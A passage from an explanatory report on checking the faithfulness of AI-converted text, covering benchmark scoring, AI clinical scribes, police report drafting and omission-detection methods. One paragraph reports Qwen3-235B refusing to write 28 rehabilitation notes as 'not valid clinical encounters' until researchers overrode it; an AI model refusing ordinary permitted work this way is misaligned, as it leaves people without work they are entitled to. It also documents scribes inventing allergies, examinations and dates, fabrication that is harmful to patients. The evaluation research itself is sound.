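Jafari and colleagues derive their weights from a judge's ratings of how relevant and how central each fact is. For a conversion, the weights can come from the harm grades in the standard instead. With the grades for the regional sales staff, and weights of 3 for high, 2 for medium, 1 for low and 0 for none, the narrative scores 11 of 14 points, or 0.79. With weights of 10, 3, 1 and 0, it scores 26 of 36, or 0.72.

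Both sets of weights are defensible, but the sales staff can't tell from either score that the narrative distorted the claim their venue bookings depend on. So the report on a conversion should name every high-harm claim that was lost or changed, whatever the total. Invented claims need their own grades, because the weights cover only claims in the source. The invented claim "Engineers have fixed the faults" could lead a test site to restart faulty equipment, while the invented detail about the team's disappointment harms nobody.

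### Averages and error-free shares

Suppose a company produces 100 newsletters with ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. Average precision is 0.95 however the errors are distributed, but the share of newsletters with no unsupported claims is 95% if all 50 errors are in five newsletters and only 50% if they are spread over 50.

The error-free share also falls as texts get longer. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, about 60% of ten-claim texts contain no error, but only 13% of forty-claim texts do. On this measure, a difference between short summaries and long reports reflects their lengths more than the models' faithfulness.

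Human labels don't settle which measure to use, because people seem to mix the two. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four benchmarks in which people had given each summary a single label, faithful or not. Strictly, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. They had five openly available models judge every sentence, then compared the human labels with both the average and the minimum of those verdicts. On two benchmarks, the average correlated better with the human labels for all five models, and on the other two it did so for three of the five. This suggests that annotators forgive an error in an otherwise good summary.

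False alarms by the models could produce the same pattern, since one is enough to fail a summary under the strict rule. To test this, Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. Reviewers should therefore mark individual claims, and the overall verdict should be calculated from those marks.

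The error-free share is more useful for text published without review, because each reader sees one newsletter, not the average. The average is better for estimating how much editing a batch will need. But the error-free share also magnifies the checker's mistakes. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of supported claims will pass only 45% of flawless forty-claim texts, so a person should review the flagged claims before anyone reports the share.

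### Benchmarks and claim checkers in 2026

FACTS Grounding is a prominent benchmark of this strict kind. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each with an instruction, a document and a request, such as to summarise or rewrite the document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens (words or word pieces) long. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the same prompts but uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. An answer fails if even one claim that needs support has none in the prompt. It also fails if it doesn't address the request, which stops models from scoring well with short, vague answers.

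Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in December 2025, with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Newer models have since replaced all four. The scores also call for caution because the judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 answers that people had rated, and the published rates imply that 252 were grounded and 68 were not. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers but wrongly marked 69 grounded answers as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly marked 42.

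If the judges erred at the same rate on the benchmark itself, a system that never strayed from its document would score only about 78%. This is a rough estimate, since judges may err more or less often on other models' answers. Still, it suggests that a score of 74.2% doesn't mean a quarter of the answers contained hallucinations, and that gaps of a few points near the top may not reflect real differences.

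The same suite also tests models on questions about images. This test scores coverage and contradictions separately, using lists of essential facts that people wrote. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68.4% against 59.9%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 57.3%), so which model looks better depends on whether omissions or contradictions do more harm.

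Claim checkers now often run on general language models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, for instance, runs four split-and-verify methods on GPT-5.4. Smaller dedicated checkers are cheaper, and Mujahid and colleagues chose a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck because it ranked highest on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled examples. But in one of the two benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues drew from that collection, all five models found fault with 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, so a checker may rank high on LLM-AggreFact partly because it is lenient.

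Anyone who uses a checker to correct a conversion should score the final version with a different kind of checker, or by hand. The summariser in *Attributable by Construction* filters its output with an entailment model, and other entailment models then score it. The paper acknowledges that this could inflate the result, so it also reports scores without the filter and human judgements of whether the source supports the claims.

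### When the output is not text

All these methods compare text with text, so a podcast, slide deck or picture must first be converted to text. A podcast transcript should come from the finished audio, because checking the script would miss a recording that someone forgot to update. But speech recognition can turn "forty thousand" into "fourteen thousand", and the checker will then count the transcription error as an error in the podcast. A transcript also loses stress and tone of voice.

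The same problem arises when the source is a video. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* replaces recorded presentations with their transcripts. If a speaker showed a number on a slide without reading it aloud, a summary that reports it correctly will look like a hallucination.

A judge can score slides and pictures directly as images. *UniPPTBench* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) converts slide decks into ordered images, checks them against a list of key points, and separately extracts statements to verify against the source. Using images preserves layout and charts, but the judge may misread a small label. Alternatively, a model can describe the picture in words. The picture may then seem to have lost a claim because the description leaves out one of the two warning signs, or to have added one because the description calls a test site "damaged" when the picture doesn't show that.

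Visual questions, such as "Are exactly two of the five sites marked?", are more focused. They help check required claims and listed prohibitions, but they don't cover details nobody thought to ask about, such as smoke, and the model answering them can miscount.

A control run can show how much error the extra step adds. For a podcast, someone can record a word-for-word reading of the source, transcribe the recording and score the transcript as usual. The reading neither adds nor omits anything, so any shortfall in precision or coverage comes from the transcription or the checker.

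## Checking written accounts made from speech, notes and documents

When the source is a recording, most systems transcribe it before writing the finished account. A checker can then compare the account with the recording or with the transcript, but comparing it only with the transcript can miss transcription errors. For example, if the speech recognition gets a drug name wrong, a clinical note can match the transcript in every claim and still misreport the consultation.

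Clinical notes and police reports have standard sections that readers expect to be filled in, and a model may fill them even if the recording doesn't contain the information.

### From consultation to clinical note

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, a language model rewrites the transcript under the headings of a template, and the clinician corrects the draft and signs it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the four parts of SOAP, a common template: what the patient reports (Subjective), what the clinician observes or measures (Objective), how the clinician interprets it (Assessment), and what happens next (Plan).

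Suppose a patient tells a doctor over the phone that a rash is "red and a bit raised", and a model writes the note. It would be faithful to write "Patient reports a red, raised rash" under Subjective. But if the model writes "Skin: red, raised rash" under Objective, the next doctor to open the record will believe that somebody examined the skin. The model could correctly write "Not examined" under Objective or leave that section empty.

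Models occasionally refuse to write a note when the template doesn't fit. Hossain and colleagues took a prompt written for primary care, whose headings included a physical examination, and ran it on 45 rehabilitation sessions. Qwen3-235B refused to write 28 of the notes on the grounds that the transcripts were not valid clinical encounters. The researchers needed the notes, so they added a paragraph to the prompt that named the setting and forbade refusals. Developers of commercial scribes are under the same pressure to make their products produce a note.

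The clinician's own note is a poor standard for scoring a scribe, and the recording, or a checked transcript of it, is fairer. Clinicians write down things they saw but nobody mentioned, so a scribe that receives only the audio loses points for omitting them. Clinicians also leave out most of what was said. In the rehabilitation sessions, the therapists' notes had about one word for every thirteen spoken. A scribe scored against such notes loses points for including true details that the therapist skipped.

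Transcripts need checking because speech recognition can hallucinate, and the model that writes a note from the transcript has no way to tell an invented sentence from a real one. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper and found that about 1% of its transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these hallucinations, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they added violence or a false association. They were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a frequent symptom of the language disorder aphasia. The tests date from 2023, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems, but long pauses are still a sensible place to start checking.

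### What three scribes got wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes (A, B and C) in the summer of 2026 and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were UK primary care recordings with real clinicians and actors as patients, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and put deliberate traps in 30 of them. Scribe A was given transcripts and produced two notes for nearly every consultation, each using a different template. Scribes B and C were given replayed audio. None of the three had access to a patient record.

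The count had a discovery stage and a refutation stage. For discovery, Claude Opus 5 checked every note twelve times, looking for one known kind of error in each of eleven passes and for any other errors in the remaining one. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. For refutation, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and were told to refute the candidate if they could at all defend doing so. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. Of the 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, about one in ten.

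The remaining findings were spread over 177 notes, 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes could find the same error, so the 618 findings amount to roughly 265 distinct errors. The largest group concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone with a heart attack.

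Many errors were in places where a clinical note normally has an entry:

| Usual entry | What the consultation contained | What the scribe wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | An inaudible name | "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Date of onset | Pain that started "yesterday" | 9 August 2026 |
| Examination | A phone call in which the clinician said they could not examine the patient | A physical examination section describing the rash |
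| Vital signs | A temperature of 37°C that the patient took at home | An observed temperature of 13.7°C |
| Tests | An ECG (a heart tracing) still to be booked | An ECG performed that day |
| Treatment | A thumb splint that the clinician proposed and took back in the next breath | The splint applied |

Two of the three products invented the examinations, across ten telephone consultations. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of their other consultations took place by phone, so they give no rate for this error. The error about the withdrawn splint occurred in only one consultation, but two products made it independently. It is hard for automatic checks to catch because the clinician did mention the splint, so a search of the transcript would find it.

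Two of these groups, invented identities and invented dates, depend on the test conditions. A scribe connected to a hospital's records could read the patient's name from them and work out which date "yesterday" meant from the date of the visit. With both groups excluded, 24.8% of the notes still had at least one verified error.

The headline rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% on the UK recordings and 28.3% on the US ones, but 18.3% on the scenarios with traps and 13.5% on the other scripted scenarios. Leaving out all the scenarios the researchers wrote would raise the overall rate to 36.8%.

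The rates were 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Only Scribe A started from a finished transcript, so its lower rate is consistent with speech recognition adding errors. Some of Scribe C's errors also look like mishearings, such as the skin cream Cetraben becoming the antihistamine cetirizine. But Scribe A is also a different product, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

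Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidate errors the models had refuted. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 findings, and a clinician with no part in it upheld 12 of 12. The samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rated important but refuted, and the clinicians called all 13 genuine errors. They accepted 45 of the 46 items, which could mean that nearly everything they saw was a real error, in which case the census undercounts, or that clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a flagged passage.

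The study has no notes written by clinicians, so it can't show whether AI scribes do worse than clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's evaluation that found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

The study comes from Composo, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. According to Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*, it sells tools that score a customer's AI application against criteria the customer chooses. Healthcare is one of its target industries, and Sebastian Fox, the study's lead author, is its chief executive. A finding that scribes often fail, and that buyers should question vendors' own error rates, is good for that business. Fox and colleagues declare the interest and state that they used no Composo product in the measurement. They also published every prompt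 and verdict, with evidence from the transcripts, so that others can repeat the procedure. But they withheld the notes and the product names, so outsiders cannot recalculate the figures for each scribe.

### The same notes under a lenient reviewer

Fox and colleagues then measured how much of the rate came from their own reviewing. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The original, strict instruction had told the model to refute a candidate whenever it was uncertain, and to excuse paraphrase, justified clinical inference, documentation conventions and anything clinically immaterial. The lenient one asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

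| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 to settle splits, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new wording changed 902 candidates from refuted to accepted and none from accepted to refuted. Acceptance rose much more for some kinds of error than for others. The strict panel accepted 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. A reviewer told to excuse errors can easily excuse a misplaced sentence, though most people would still move it.

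Neither instruction gives the true rate. The clinicians' verdicts on the 13 refuted candidates suggest that the strict instruction is too strict, but 13 is a small sample. A lenient reviewer that flags nearly every note does little to help a hospital choose between products.

Published error rates are therefore almost useless for comparing scribes unless their notes were reviewed in the same way. If one vendor reports errors in 10% of its notes and another in 40%, that 30-point gap is less than half the difference that changing the review instructions made on identical notes. Vendors' own studies show a similar effect. Fox and colleagues cite one in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. In another, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%.

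Using one instruction for all products only partly solves the problem. Under the strict panel, the highest share of accepted candidates for any scribe was four and a half times the lowest. Under the lenient instruction the ratio was 1.2, and Scribes B and C changed places. A hospital comparing scribes should run them on the same recordings and score the notes under both a strict and a lenient instruction. If the two instructions put the scribes in different orders, the scores don't establish a ranking.

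Such a test is affordable. The census cost about $530 in model calls, not counting the time to play the audio. But a sample of 115 notes is too small to distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten points, because the sample's rate of 27.8% had a confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%.

### Errors per sentence and errors per note

In an earlier study, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. Fox and colleagues report that the study found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences, and add that it too has ties to a vendor. The 1.47% rate looks about twenty times better than the 31.3% above.

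Most of that difference could come from the unit counted, because longer texts are more likely to contain at least one error, as with the newsletters. At 1.47% per sentence, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain a hallucination if errors were independent. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower. In the census, more than half of the notes had no verified finding, and the worst had 18. The 31.3% covers omissions and wrong values as well as additions. The two studies also used different notes, models and reviewers, so nobody can tell whether they disagree.

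The two sentence rates can't be compared directly either, because a transcript has more sentences than a note. According to Hossain and colleagues' figures, the simulated US consultations are about two and a half times as long as their notes. At that ratio, a 30-sentence note would have 0.4 hallucinations on average, and its 75-sentence transcript would have 2.6 omissions. That is about six omissions for every hallucination, whereas the ratio of the percentages is only about two. People also tend to speak in shorter sentences than they write, which would widen the gap.

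### From body camera to police report

Police report software follows much the same steps. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, described how Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon, works. An officer picks a video file, the software transcribes its audio, and a language model (GPT-4 at the time) turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual police report format. The officer can then edit the draft.

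Police reports are written in the first person, which creates a problem that clinical notes share only partly. A police report is supposed to contain what the officer saw, smelled and believed, and a microphone records none of these. Suppose an officer asks a driver, "Have you been drinking?" The transcript supports the claim that she asked, but not "I smelled alcohol on his breath", even though that sentence would be typical of a police report and might be true.

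Draft One handles this sensibly by inserting prompts for missing details, such as what a suspect looked like. A sergeant in Heber City, Utah, demonstrated it for the local newspaper, and the Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) describes a draft full of these prompts. The officer has to edit or delete each one to continue. A prompt leaves the gap visible, which is safer than supplying a name, as the scribes tend to do. A competing product, Code Four, can also draw on some of what the video shows.

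The best-known error in this field is a draft police report that said an officer had turned into a frog. Most accounts place it in Heber City. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported in December 2025 that the error had happened there earlier that month, and that the software had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* repeated this version in January 2026.

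The Park Record's account differs and is more convincing. Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about the frog in late October, before his department began its own trial in early November. He had heard the story from his son-in-law, who works for the police department in West Jordan, another Utah city. The draft came from that department. In Sever's version, a magic book also appeared and granted wishes, and the film was something like *Harry Potter*. KSL's *AI revolution* confirms that West Jordan's police use AI to help write reports.

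A Heber City sergeant told FOX 13 that "we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports", so a second frog error may have occurred in December. Given the dates, though, it seems more likely that the earlier story was retold. It is also uncertain which program made the error. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making* (2026) attributes it to Draft One, but FOX 13 didn't name the program.

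The error shows why it matters which source a draft is checked against. The film's dialogue was on the recording, so a checker that compared the draft with an accurate transcript might well have marked the frog as supported. The transcript had no note that the voice came from a television. Any officer would notice a frog in a report, but if a character in a television crime drama had shouted "He's got a gun", the draft might have included an armed suspect, and a tired officer could easily have missed the error.

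Departments rely on officers to catch such errors, and Axon offers a setting that tests whether they do. It inserts obvious mistakes into every draft that the officer must correct before continuing. The sheriff's office in neighboring Summit County considered the setting essential. With it on, the software saved too little time to be worth the money, and the office dropped the software after the trial. Heber City's police had the setting off, and their chief told the Park Record that he hadn't known about it. According to a report quoted by Techdirt, Axon's chief executive has said most agencies leave it off.

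Departments report that AI saves time, but some of the time saved may have been useful. In May 2026, Sever said in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) that a report that once took an hour now took about ten minutes. Officers probably spent some of the other fifty minutes working out what had happened, as well as typing.

Reading a draft can also alter the memory that an officer or clinician relies on to check it. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told the Park Record that people absorb other people's observations into their own memory. An officer who reads a fluent draft before recalling the scene may later testify to what the draft says instead of what they saw. Writing down a few key facts before reading the draft would help.

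In November, Lund (2026) reported in *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* that an Arizona judge had released a man accused of driving under the influence after it emerged that the officer had used AI in the arrest report.

### From notes and documents to prose

Working from written sources avoids errors in transcribing speech, but a model can still get wrong who said what and how things are connected. Suppose the manager's notes for the launch email had read "faults at two sites; label not approved; launch now 19 May". To turn these notes into a narrative, the model has to connect them, and "The launch has moved to 19 May because the label is not yet approved" is as fluent as the correct version. The email could include every point in the notes and still give the wrong reason for the new date, because the model had to guess it.

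With longer documents, many of the problems again involve connections and attributions. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, in the versions available in July and August 2025, on a collection of 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. Half were news articles, and most of the rest were legal documents. They asked each tool five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments to point-by-point details of particular court cases, and varied how many of the documents it received.

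Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% (2 of 15) for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. Hagar and colleagues reasonably advise newsrooms to prefer tools that enforce citations, but the evidence for this advice is thin. If all three tools were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would still produce two or fewer of the 12 faulty responses about 7% of the time. Also, a single annotator made all the judgements.

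The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. The models rarely invented names or numbers, but they added unsupported descriptions, such as saying that an article was "written for a general audience", and dropped attributions. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Someone who checks only names, dates and figures will miss both kinds of error. The checker should also identify who expressed each opinion in the source.

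The choice of documents can matter as much as the choice of model. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested small models that a newsroom can run on its own computers. On an index of hallucination severity, where lower is better, GPT-OSS 20B scored 1.50 when it wrote about one set of documents and 22.50 when it wrote about another. Qwen 3 14B produced the equivalent of one or two minor hallucinations per report on both sets. A newsroom should therefore test a model on documents like its own before relying on a score measured on other documents.

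Summaries of scientific papers also tend to drop the limits on whom a result applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for results that had become broader. For example, "patients in the trial improved" might become "the treatment improves symptoms", which turns a finding about some people in the past into a claim about everyone. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened results in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

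There is little reason to assume that overgeneralization has gone away, although newer models have since replaced most of those ten. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse, and Belem and colleagues measured a related fault, shifts in certainty, in 2026 models. Checkers can easily search for sentences that use the present tense where the paper used the past, or that drop a phrase such as "in this sample", and compare them with the original.

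## Finding what the converted version left out

If a newsletter based on the launch email reports that engineers have fixed the faults, a checker can search the email for a repair and find none. The missing budget is harder to catch because nothing in the newsletter points to it. Someone who reads only the newsletter won't suspect that the email mentioned money, and someone who reads both has to remember the budget and notice that the newsletter leaves it out.

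Models are much worse at spotting omissions than additions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in answer keys and asked models to review the keys. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. The researchers point out that a reviewer can challenge a written answer, but has to think of a missing one first.

### Deleted lines and the attention explanation

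An earlier test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), gave 14 models a poem, number sequence or code change and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, then asked them to list what had been left out. A short program could do this by comparing the two texts line by line, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4o reached 42.0%.

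The researchers then inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines. The three models tested this way found nearly all the insertions in poems (an F1 of about 99.5%) and scored at least 86.2% on code. They scored 56.9% lower on average at finding deletions.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism that language models use to draw on earlier text. Roughly, the model forms a query at each position, compares it with a key for every position it can look back to, and takes most of its information from the best matches. A deleted line has no position, so it has no key for a query to match. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%.

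This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader, whatever the mechanism. Attention can also register some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature inside a model that the word "twitter" suppresses, so activity in the feature implies that the word is absent. This only works for a particular word, so a model may be able to detect that a named item is missing but still do badly when asked whether anything is missing.

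### Clinical notes with a known gap

Comparing line by line doesn't work for most conversions, because the model rewords everything. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for this harder case. It has 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with a single error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

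The notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultations can't serve as an answer key, because a scribe that missed the same fact as the clinician would lose no points for it. The researchers had a model audit 98 of these notes against the transcripts, and it found discrepancies that mattered in all of them, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Most often a fact was missing, but some notes had also dropped a hedge. One turned "I think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. The audit was strict, and one of the collections consists of deliberately terse notes, so the notes are not as bad as these results suggest.

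The team therefore built the key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts of each consultation without seeing any note. Three further checks were for unsupported items, trivial items and items that could not have come from the transcript. The researchers then used the list to repair the clinician's note and took the repaired note as the clean version.

Removing a fact took more work than expected because clinical notes are repetitive. A model first located every statement of each fact and found that 32% of the facts appeared more than once. For some pairs, the researchers deleted every statement of the fact, and for others only the main one. Models from two families then checked that the deletion had worked, that no other fact had been removed, and that the note still read naturally. A third model call settled disagreements. Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed, and the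 rest often failed because a trace of the fact remained somewhere in the note. The researchers discarded the failed attempts.

### Ordering a pair and judging a single note

Paired discrimination measures how often a judge scores the flawed note below the clean version of the same note. The judge scores each note separately, and a tie counts as half. A judge that always gets the order right gets a result of 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5.

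Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model. In some, the model checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while in others it also checked whether anything important was missing. The researchers also varied the answer format (yes/no or a score from 0 to 10) and whether they asked the model once or eight times. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the design that did best on omissions gave the incomplete note the lower score in only 43% of pairs. It gave both notes the same score in 41% and the incomplete note the higher score in 16%. Ties count as half, so its result is 0.43 + 0.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.63.

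Paired discrimination is easier than real use, because a hospital has only one note for each consultation and no clean version to compare it with. It needs a cut-off score below which someone should check the note. Suppose a judge gives one clean note 9 and its incomplete version 8, and in another consultation gives the clean note 7 and the incomplete version 6. The judge has ordered both pairs correctly, but any cut-off that flags the incomplete note with 8 also flags the clean note with 7.

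Single-note results therefore need both the share of incomplete notes that the judge flags (detection) and the share of clean notes that it flags (false alarms). The two yes/no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the clean ones. The choice of model also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with one of the scored prompts, flagging 2.1% of the clean notes, but it still flagged only 19.9% of the incomplete ones.

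Better instructions helped only a little. One prompt from the company's product included the rule that omissions were not errors, and deleting that rule changed little. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 12.1%. Giving the judge more room to reason helped with some prompts but not others.

Human reviewers may be no worse at catching omissions than at catching plain mistakes. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with about the same success on both kinds. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

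### Turning one open question into many closed ones

The repair is to stop asking whether anything is missing. A model first lists the facts that the source establishes, and then checks for each fact whether the converted version contains it. Each question now names something to look for. The pipeline version has five steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without any note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 per consultation.
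2. A second call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A third call receives the note and the list, without the grades, and decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. A fourth call looks again for the facts that seem absent. It can reverse a verdict only by quoting the passage that contains the fact, and software confirms that the quotation is in the note.
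5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The last step, the rule about critical facts, catches more incomplete notes than the conventional approach of averaging the verdicts into a coverage score, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. In a test on 151 of the pairs, clean notes had an average score of 0.953 and incomplete ones 0.929. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule caught 20.6% of the incomplete notes, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%.

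The other version does everything in a single call. Its prompt came from a prompt optimiser, a program in which one model rewrites a prompt after reading about the mistakes a judge made with it. The prompt has the judge list the important facts, check the note for them, and then check the note's own statements against the transcript. This requires a large reasoning budget. The system flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. In the results below, a note counts as flagged if at least two of three runs flagged it.

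On the full benchmark, the single call detected 36.9% of the incomplete notes with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, while the pipeline detected 24.6% with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. The pipeline costs about ten times as much ($0.45 a note against $0.046), but each of its flags identifies the missing fact, so a reviewer can go straight to it.

The pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, which could explain its better results. They also designed the pipeline and sell evaluation tools. But a deliberately crude fact-list checker with entirely different prompts ordered the omission pairs about as well as a simpler version of the pipeline (0.801 against 0.786). In a control experiment, giving an ordinary judge the fact list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired result from 0.570 to 0.634. Separate verdicts on a similar list reached 0.786, which suggests that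 most of the gain comes from judging each fact separately.

The first step is a more serious worry, because the list of facts can have omissions too. Chen and colleagues found that models are much worse at listing the members of a set than at judging candidates one by one. Qwen2.5-72B, answering in one pass without reasoning, had an F1 of 0.48 at listing and 0.77 at judging. In the clinical study, the listing step recovered 646 of 650 facts from consultations that the team had scripted. On real recordings, the first version of the prompt produced unusable lists for 19 of 57, partly because the model presented garbled speech as definite fact. Several corrections brought that down to 4. Anyone who uses the method on a recording should read the list before trusting the verdicts.

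The pipeline also needs a separate check for invented content, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any facts from it. On added or altered content, the pipeline's coverage score has a paired result of only 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single call.

### What the flags mean for 1,000 notes

The scribe census by Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, of which 154 have an omission and 846 don't, and the two methods perform as they did on the benchmark:

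| | Single call | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete notes flagged | 57 | 38 |
| Incomplete notes missed | 97 | 116 |
| Complete notes flagged | 52 | 23 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 52% | 62% |

Reviewers who read the 109 notes flagged by the single call would find 57 with omissions, compared with about 17 in 109 notes picked at random, so the flags save a lot of work. But unflagged notes are only somewhat less likely than average to have an omission. About 11% of them would have one, compared with 15.4% of all notes.

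The false-alarm figures are uncertain because the benchmark has only 112 clean notes, of which the single call wrongly flagged 7. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 3.1% to 12.3%, which would mean 26 to 104 false alarms in the clinic.

The benchmark's thresholds also failed to transfer to real products. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the census had found nothing wrong. The single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with omissions and 44.2% of the others, while the pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4%. At those rates, the single call would correctly flag 131 of the clinic's notes and wrongly flag 374.

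Some of those false alarms are probably real omissions, since the census used a strict standard and could have cleared notes that lacked something. The pipeline flagged about two facts as missing per real note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark, where the researchers had removed only one. When the single call's cut-off was lowered to flag only scores below 8, its detection rate was 32.2% and its false-alarm rate was 5.2%. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the new cut-off on the same notes they used to measure it. At the original cut-off, the single call's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products. A clinic would have to set its own cut-off using notes from its own scribe that people have checked.

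### Facts that survive in the wrong place

Both methods fail when a note is missing the main statement of a fact but still contains a restatement of it. Of the 57 such notes in the benchmark's evaluation set, the single call flagged 4 and the pipeline flagged none.

These notes have arguably lost nothing, but in 55 of the 61 cases in the whole benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one. If a penicillin allergy survives only in a remark about the choice of antibiotic, a doctor who checks the allergy list before prescribing won't see it. The methods are also partly following instructions, since the published prompt for the simpler version of the pipeline tells the model to count a fact as present even if it is in an unexpected section.

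Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, for example by looking at whether the allergy list contains the patient's allergy. They haven't tested this, but it would be easy to try on any converted version with fixed headings, if someone has already decided which facts belong under each one.

### Grading what is missing

The pipeline's rule depends on which facts count as critical, and models disagree about this unless someone defines the grades. Two models from successive generations of one family graded the same 171 details and agreed on 66% of them. Some of that agreement may be accidental, because graders who favour the same grade will often match by chance. If two graders each picked "critical" at random 70% of the time and "supporting" 30% of the time, they would agree on 58% of items (0.7² + 0.3²).

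Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

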